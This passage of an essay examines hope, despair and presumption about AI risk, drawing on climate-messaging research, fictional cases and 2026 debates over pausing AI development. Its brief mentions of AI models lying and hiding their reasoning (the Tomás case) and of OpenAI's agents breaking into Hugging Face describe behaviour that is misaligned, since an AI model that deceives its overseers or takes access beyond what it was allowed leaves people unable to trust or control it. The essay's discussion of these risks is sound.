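The course taught educators at science centres to discuss climate change with visitors. On a scale from 0 (never) to 8 (every day), they rated how often they did so at 2.86 before the course and 4.19 about six months after it. They became more determined to have these conversations and felt they knew better how to have them, but only the second change predicted who went on to talk more. The study had no control group and relied on the educators' own reports, so the course may have had a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Still, the results suggest that encouraging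 people may not be enough unless they also learn what to do.

The course also had an unusually large influence on the combined results. The experiments that raised hope the most also seemed to raise engagement the most, but this relationship disappeared when Geiger and colleagues excluded the course. Some messages may therefore make people hopeful and make them act without the hope causing the action.

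Optimistic news can leave people less motivated than pessimistic news. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing carbon emissions. The good news was real, since emissions had stopped growing in 2014. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help cut emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message didn't increase their sense of efficacy either.

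This finding is evidence more against optimistic messages than against hope, because the message described how well things were going rather than what readers could do. It also resembles Aquinas's account of complacency, in which people who feel secure stop seeing the difficulty.

Optimism doesn't always make people idle, however. *Considering the role of behaviors in sustainability and climate change education* reviews research linking naive optimism, the assumption that the problem can and will be solved, with more environmental behaviour. *Efficacy and resilience are associated with environmental action*, an exploratory study of students, found no significant correlation between optimism and environmental action, though hope was correlated with taking the lead in it. These mixed results are a good reason not to treat every optimist as presumptuous.

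Gloom isn't a dependable alternative. Researchers who ran a global study wrote on Resilience that messages of doom had no effect on people's beliefs about climate change or support for policies, and backfired when people were asked to do something that took more effort. Writing a letter to future generations about one's own climate actions was among the most effective ways to increase both belief and support. In Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, the researchers say more mildly that gloom does not always spur action. Hornsey and Fielding's pessimistic message left people more motivated than their optimistic one did, but feeling motivated is easier than doing something that takes effort.

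Hope and fear may both motivate action. In two experiments, people who imagined a society that had adapted well to climate change became more hopeful, and this seemed to make them more willing to join collective action. In one of them, imagining a dystopia had a similar effect through fear. *Survey finds support for climate interventions is tied to both hope and worry* (2025) reports that both feelings were associated with support among more than 30,000 people in 30 countries.

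The largest recent experiment was more encouraging. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective was telling people both that acting together works and that it is emotionally rewarding, which increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Stanford University (2026) reports the increase as up to 30%. Both figures could be right if about a third of people would have acted anyway. The actions included sharing a video, starting a conversation and signing up for a newsletter, which are useful but take little effort.

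Stanford University also reports that people who are confident in the government's effectiveness engage more with climate change. Presumptuous citizens would instead leave the problem to the government. Perhaps people are more willing to petition a government that they think can do something. If so, people can trust others to help and still make an effort themselves, as in Lamb's account of hoping in other citizens.

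Raising hope doesn't necessarily change what people plan to do. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes a trial in which 932 adolescents watched short videos. Those who saw positive ones became more hopeful on 6 of 11 questions, compared with 2 in the control group, but the trial found no significant change in what they intended to do. Hope might still help with work that needs new ideas. Sustainability Online's *Hope, not fear, can inspire creative problem-solving around sustainability, study suggests* describes research with nearly 500 people that compared a hopeful climate video with a frightening one. The hopeful video had uplifting music and also described possible solutions, so it may have worked by giving viewers ideas to build on.

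People show a virtue over years, much longer than the few minutes a video lasts. The nearest thing to evidence about a lasting disposition is *Hope and the Life Course* (Graham and Mujcic, 2025), which followed 25,000 Australian adults for 14 years. Those with high levels of hope later had better health, education and jobs, and they adapted faster after major setbacks. The study measured hope before the outcomes, which is an advantage over a single survey, but something else, such as a secure childhood, could have produced both the hope and the outcomes. It also looked at general hope and personal benefits, so it doesn't show whether hopeful people do more about a danger that everyone shares.

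### How little is known about AI

There is very little direct evidence on whether hope, fatalism or complacency about AI changes what people do. Surveys have measured worry. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of how people react when political campaigns use AI to contact them, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and Britain about four dangers: lost jobs, loss of control over our lives, military escalation and threats to humanity's existence. Their average score was 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they were fairly worried. But a campaigner and someone who has given up could both score very high, because none of the four questions was about whether people can still prevent the harm.

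An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give some people a warning about AI, others the same warning with a possible remedy, and others an unrelated text. A few weeks later they could check who had contacted a politician or gone to a meeting. Choosing the remedy would be hard, since experts disagree about what would work.

Evidence about morale in AI safety work is mostly anecdotal. Jeffrey Ladish described one researcher whose motivation had suffered, and Axios spoke to a few dozen people who had their own reasons for talking. A survey of current staff would be better but could still mislead, because people who despaired may already have left. To avoid this, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years, including those who quit.

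Until someone does this work, the climate studies are the best guide, though an imperfect one. Most of their participants were students or members of the public who were at least somewhat concerned and not very active. Only one of the 46 studies that Geiger and colleagues combined focused on climate activists, who are probably the closest match for people working on AI safety. Saving energy at home has no obvious equivalent for AI, so the results about political action are more relevant than Ojala's.

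The line between constructive and false hope is also harder to draw for AI than for climate change. Scientists know that burning less fossil fuel will limit warming, so a survey can fairly count the belief that nature will take care of it as false hope. If a survey about AI did the same with the belief that technology will solve the problem, it would group Jan Leike, who wants AI to do alignment research and has thought hard about what that would require, with people who have never considered the question. Researchers would have to ask what people think the solution requires and whether anyone is doing it.

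Climate researchers can usually count more engagement as a good result. But an AI engineer who becomes more hopeful might put the extra effort into making models more capable, which could increase the danger. That effort would still count as a success in a study that measured only how hard she worked.

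## How a hoping person acts

To judge whether an engineer hopes well, we can look at what she is aiming at, whom she depends on and what she would do if her plan failed. The hours she works are less informative, because she may be working on the wrong thing.

### Five habits

Nadia, a fictional example, runs a small charity that campaigns for a law requiring outside experts to test powerful AI models before release. If she hopes well, she will show five habits. They follow from Aquinas's idea of a difficult good that people pursue partly with others' help, though he never listed them.

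| Habit | What Nadia does | Lapse towards despair | Lapse towards presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the good, its obstacles and a route | Writes down what the law should require, who will oppose it and how it could pass | Can list every obstacle but no longer looks for a way past them | Describes the safer world the law will bring but not how it would pass |
| Taking a share of the work | Drafts the testing rules, which she knows how to do | Fills her days with conferences so that she needn't face the draft | Leaves it to bigger charities, or tries to write the whole law alone |
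| Relying on others on stated conditions | Backs a senator as long as he keeps the penalties in the bill | Trusts no politician and works with none | Backs him whatever he takes out |
| Setting in advance what would change the plan | Will turn to state laws if the bill is still in committee in June | Treats one bad week as proof that the plan has failed | Explains in July why June was too early to judge |
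| Dropping one hope without dropping the rest | Gives up on the bill when it dies and starts on the states | Concludes that nobody will ever regulate AI | Keeps lobbying for the dead bill, or decides that companies will run the tests anyway |

A hoping person's route needn't be likely to succeed, but it has to be definite enough for her to notice when something blocks it. As with "playing to your outs", she should avoid tactics that would block routes she hasn't thought of.

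Nadia chooses the June date in January because by June she will have spent her budget and called in favours, and she will find reasons to continue. With a fixed date, she might quit a week before the vote, so she can extend it if she can tell her board what new fact justifies the extension. She should keep the date from her opponents, who would otherwise only have to stall until July. But she should tell the senator her condition about the penalties, because it can't influence him unless he knows about it.

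### The virtues they need

Nadia could have all five habits and still choose a foolish date or the wrong senator. She also needs prudence, which for Aquinas meant good judgement about what to do rather than caution. She needs humility to accept help and to admit that the bill has failed, and courage if a powerful company threatens to sue her.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes hope part of courage. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she describes courage about technology as a reliable disposition to fear and hope intelligently about the moral and material dangers and opportunities of new technologies. Since the dangers include moral ones, a brave engineer fears doing wrong as well as being harmed. Someone who refuses every new technology out of fear isn't brave, because courage also involves hoping intelligently about the opportunities.

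Even if courage already includes intelligent hope, a separate virtue of hope is useful because people lose hope for reasons other than danger. Courage helps people face threats, and hope also helps them persist through tedious work. A diplomat with a secure job may give up on an AI treaty because the meetings are dull and the drafts keep getting longer. His condition is closer to acedia, the weariness that Aquinas thought led to despair, than to cowardice.

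Fear is well directed when it is about the real danger and leads to useful action. An engineer who fears that a model is hiding its reasoning can look for evidence that it is. Fear is poorly directed in a manager who is more afraid of missing a launch date than of releasing an unsafe model.

### Learning to hope well

Aristotle thought people acquire virtues by practice. Nobody can practise hope on the end of the world, but people can practise it on smaller projects. They can say when they expect to finish a project, what would make them drop it and whom they are counting on, then compare this with what happened. Vallor draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions, which all include self-examination in moral training. But self-examination has limits here, because despair often feels like realism to the person who has it, and presumption feels like confidence. A colleague who has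 seen Nadia's June date is more likely to notice if she ignores it.

It's unclear how far skill at small hopes carries over to large ones. The climate course for science educators is modestly encouraging, since participants who felt they had learned how to hold the conversations went on to hold more of them.

Companies and governments could adopt the same habits, which might then outlast any one person's resolve. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether groups, and even civilizations, can have virtues. Sandberg finds it too strict to call a group virtuous only if most of its members are, because groups can do things that no member can do alone, such as navigate a naval ship. By the same reasoning, a company of careful engineers might be reckless if it released every model automatically unless someone objected within a day, and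 a company with more ordinary staff might be careful because two separate teams had to approve each release.

Some philosophers think a group is virtuous if it reliably behaves virtuously. Miranda Fricker, whom Sandberg discusses, thinks its members must also commit themselves to an end because it is good. Sandberg notes that a market in which selfish traders make everyone richer would not meet her condition.

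He considers the objection that laws of economics or sociology fix what a whole civilization does, whatever anyone intends. He answers with Karl Popper's argument that new ideas change history and that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. He also mentions the 1944 Bretton Woods meeting, where a particular group of people set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. This is also a reply to fatalism.

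Sandberg's candidate virtues for a civilization include patience, caution, bravery and responsible use of technology, but not hope. He excludes temperance because a civilization probably feels no pleasure or pain, which would also rule out hope as a feeling. But the five habits don't depend on feelings. Governments could write a treaty that identifies a danger, divides up the work, provides for inspections and specifies which findings would stop development. Sandberg thinks humanity has too little control over its collective actions to count as fully autonomous now, because no authority stands above the states. But he cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a case where coordination worked. Treaties also need officials who will act on an alarming finding, so institutions can't replace people who hope well, though they can support them.

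### Three cases

Tomás, an alignment researcher, spent three years on a tool for detecting when an AI model is lying by examining its internal activity. Before trying it on the newest model, he wrote that he would abandon the approach if it missed more than one lie in 20. The tool missed one in four. He gave himself two weeks to look for a mistake in the test, found none, published the failure and tried to work out which of his assumptions was wrong. It would have been presumption to relax the standard after seeing the result or to trust that the next model would be easier to read, and despair to decide that nobody could ever align AI.

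The failure should lower his wider hope more if the other approaches share an assumption that it undermines. Suppose there are five approaches, including his, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Without his approach, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so he should be only eight percentage points less confident. But if all five assume that a model's internal activity reveals what it believes, and his experiment undermines that assumption, he should lower his estimate much further. Finding out whether the other approaches share this weakness may be the most useful thing he can do next.

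Ines trains models at an AI company and thinks her employer could cause a catastrophe. In the autumn of 2026, several writers argued about what people like her should do. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) explains one answer, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", under which she would quit immediately and tell the media and governments why. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes this. Under Alexander's fallback plan, as Buterin describes it, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then use their lead to make it safer. Buterin replies that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who just want their own side to win.

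Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September supports this second claim, since it set off a huge public discussion of extinction. But Lambert (2026) points out in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that people had been warning about AI for years with little public response. He thinks this resignation spread because the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had already made people uneasy. Ines would be presuming if she counted on her own resignation getting the same reaction.

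If she stays, she should write down her conditions for staying. They might be that her team can delay a launch, that managers gave proper answers to her last two warnings, and that her work does more to make models safe than to make them powerful. She could give the list to a friend outside the company and agree to review it together in March. If she says that someone worse would replace her, she should be able to name something she did that the replacement wouldn't have done. If the conditions aren't met and she stays anyway, she may be presuming she has influence that she lacks, or she may have stopped caring whether she has any.

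Mowshowitz also holds that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself. If he is right, no list of conditions would justify Ines in training more powerful models, because hoping for a good result doesn't excuse a wrong act. She would first have to decide whether he is right.

Rosa drives a school bus, has no influence over any AI company, and can spare about two hours a month. She reads what safety researchers say about whether they have what they need, and she writes to her representative when a bill is close to a vote. A staffer may only add her email to a tally, but the office can see from the tally what voters care about. Early 2027 would be a good time to write, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls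 for legislation, though the White House may resist it.

Rosa then checks how her representative voted and takes it into account at the next election. Giving up voting on the issue because she thinks one vote can't matter would be a small act of despair, while writing once and assuming that Congress will take care of it would be presumptuous.

### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. A copy that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The anonymous signatures suggest that some employees thought signing was risky, so signing by name may have taken some courage.

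The signers named a good, an obstacle and a route. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, quotes them as saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this isn't guaranteed. They said society may need to buy time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same obstacle.

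The letter is weaker on the other habits. Mowshowitz points out that the signers asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. "Tools" could cover almost anything, so it would be hard to tell whether the government had done what the signers asked. They also make no promise about what they will do if it doesn't act.

How much this matters depends on who signs. A junior engineer who signs the letter may have done much of what she can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, and they can slow their own companies. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". His statement sets no limit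 either, although OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Mowshowitz wrote that the letter noticeably raised his hope that humanity would survive, partly because so many people were willing to sign it. This is a sound reason to become more hopeful, since he had learned something about the people he was relying on.

### Amodei's speed limit

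*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies must slow how fast they make models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the overall pace of development. Amodei also gives a good answer to fatalism. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what people do.

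Under the speed limit, a company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. So Amodei has taken on part of the work, though critics disagree about whether that part is anywhere near large enough.

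Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly believe that Amodei offers to wait only 14 days per generation of models. He supposes that after six more generations, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. The 14-day waits would then delay disaster by 84 days in total, while the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540, but Amodei won't adopt the longer wait alone. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

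Amodei answers that stopping would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, recommends an option between Amodei's position and Häggström's, in which a leading company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. Anthropic could try something similar by waiting 90 days once and returning to 14 if no rival matched it. Irving admits that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about why others had or hadn't followed, which they tend not to do. Still, such a trial would show whether rivals would follow, which neither Amodei nor his critics can know now.

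Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is the right kind of commitment, but it would be worth much more if he said what evidence would convince him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The two weaknesses are related, because it is hard to say what would refute a belief without first giving the reasons for it.

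AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises a similar suspicion that the big companies want to secure their position and block new competitors. Sacks had been suspicious for months, and in September he suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

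Sacks could be right about the effect of some of these rules. A large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one, and if everyone has to wait, the leading company may keep its lead. But the waiting period would restrict only companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Companies also sometimes ask for rules that are good for both them and the public, and if self-interest alone discredited a proposal, no AI company could credibly ask for limits on itself. The sensible response is to look at who would write the rules and whether small developers would be exempt.

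Nadia could rely on Amodei the way she relies on her senator. She could support his proposals as long as Anthropic keeps its waiting period and accepts outside evaluators, and withdraw her support if it lobbies to weaken the bill.

### Nehemiah's wall

Companies and legislators make up only a small part of the public. In his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) observes that some people compete over new technologies and others reflect on them, but most watch from afar, "merely hoping for the best". Those who could easily help but leave it to others are presuming.

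Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel wanted a tower that would reach the heavens and make a name for them, and they trusted entirely in themselves. They resemble Aquinas's presumptuous people, who attempt too much because they want glory. When Nehemiah, who served the king of Persia, heard that the walls of Jerusalem lay in ruins, he prayed and asked the king for permission to go. He inspected the damage in silence before he proposed anything. Then he gave each family a section of wall to rebuild, listened to their concerns and dealt with the opposition.

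Nehemiah has most of the habits that Nadia needs. He knows what he wants and what stands in the way, gets help from people more powerful than he is, and divides the work so that nobody has to build the whole wall. Leo says scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, teachers and legislators each have a section to build now.

In a chapter mainly about war and peace, he also describes Rosa's temptation, the thought that our problems are too big and we are too small. He calls it a polite form of resignation, often disguised as realism. True realism, he says, begins by identifying people's interests, fears and constraints to find out what they can achieve. He grants that people differ greatly in power but thinks everyone is responsible for something within their reach.

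A secular reader can accept all of this, but not Leo's reason for confidence, which is that God's kingdom is growing and the holy city will come in the end as a gift. Without that belief, she has no guarantee that anyone will finish the wall. She also faces a harder problem than Nehemiah's families did, because they knew how to build walls and nobody yet knows how to align an AI much more intelligent than people.

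The comparison still helps her in one way, because a city wall fails at its weakest section, and a gap left by one family would waste the other families' careful work. The same may be true of AI if a single careless company can cause a catastrophe. Somebody therefore has to check the whole wall for gaps, which is roughly the job Nadia wants outside testers to do. In the biblical account, Nehemiah also had half his men stand guard with spears while the other half kept building.
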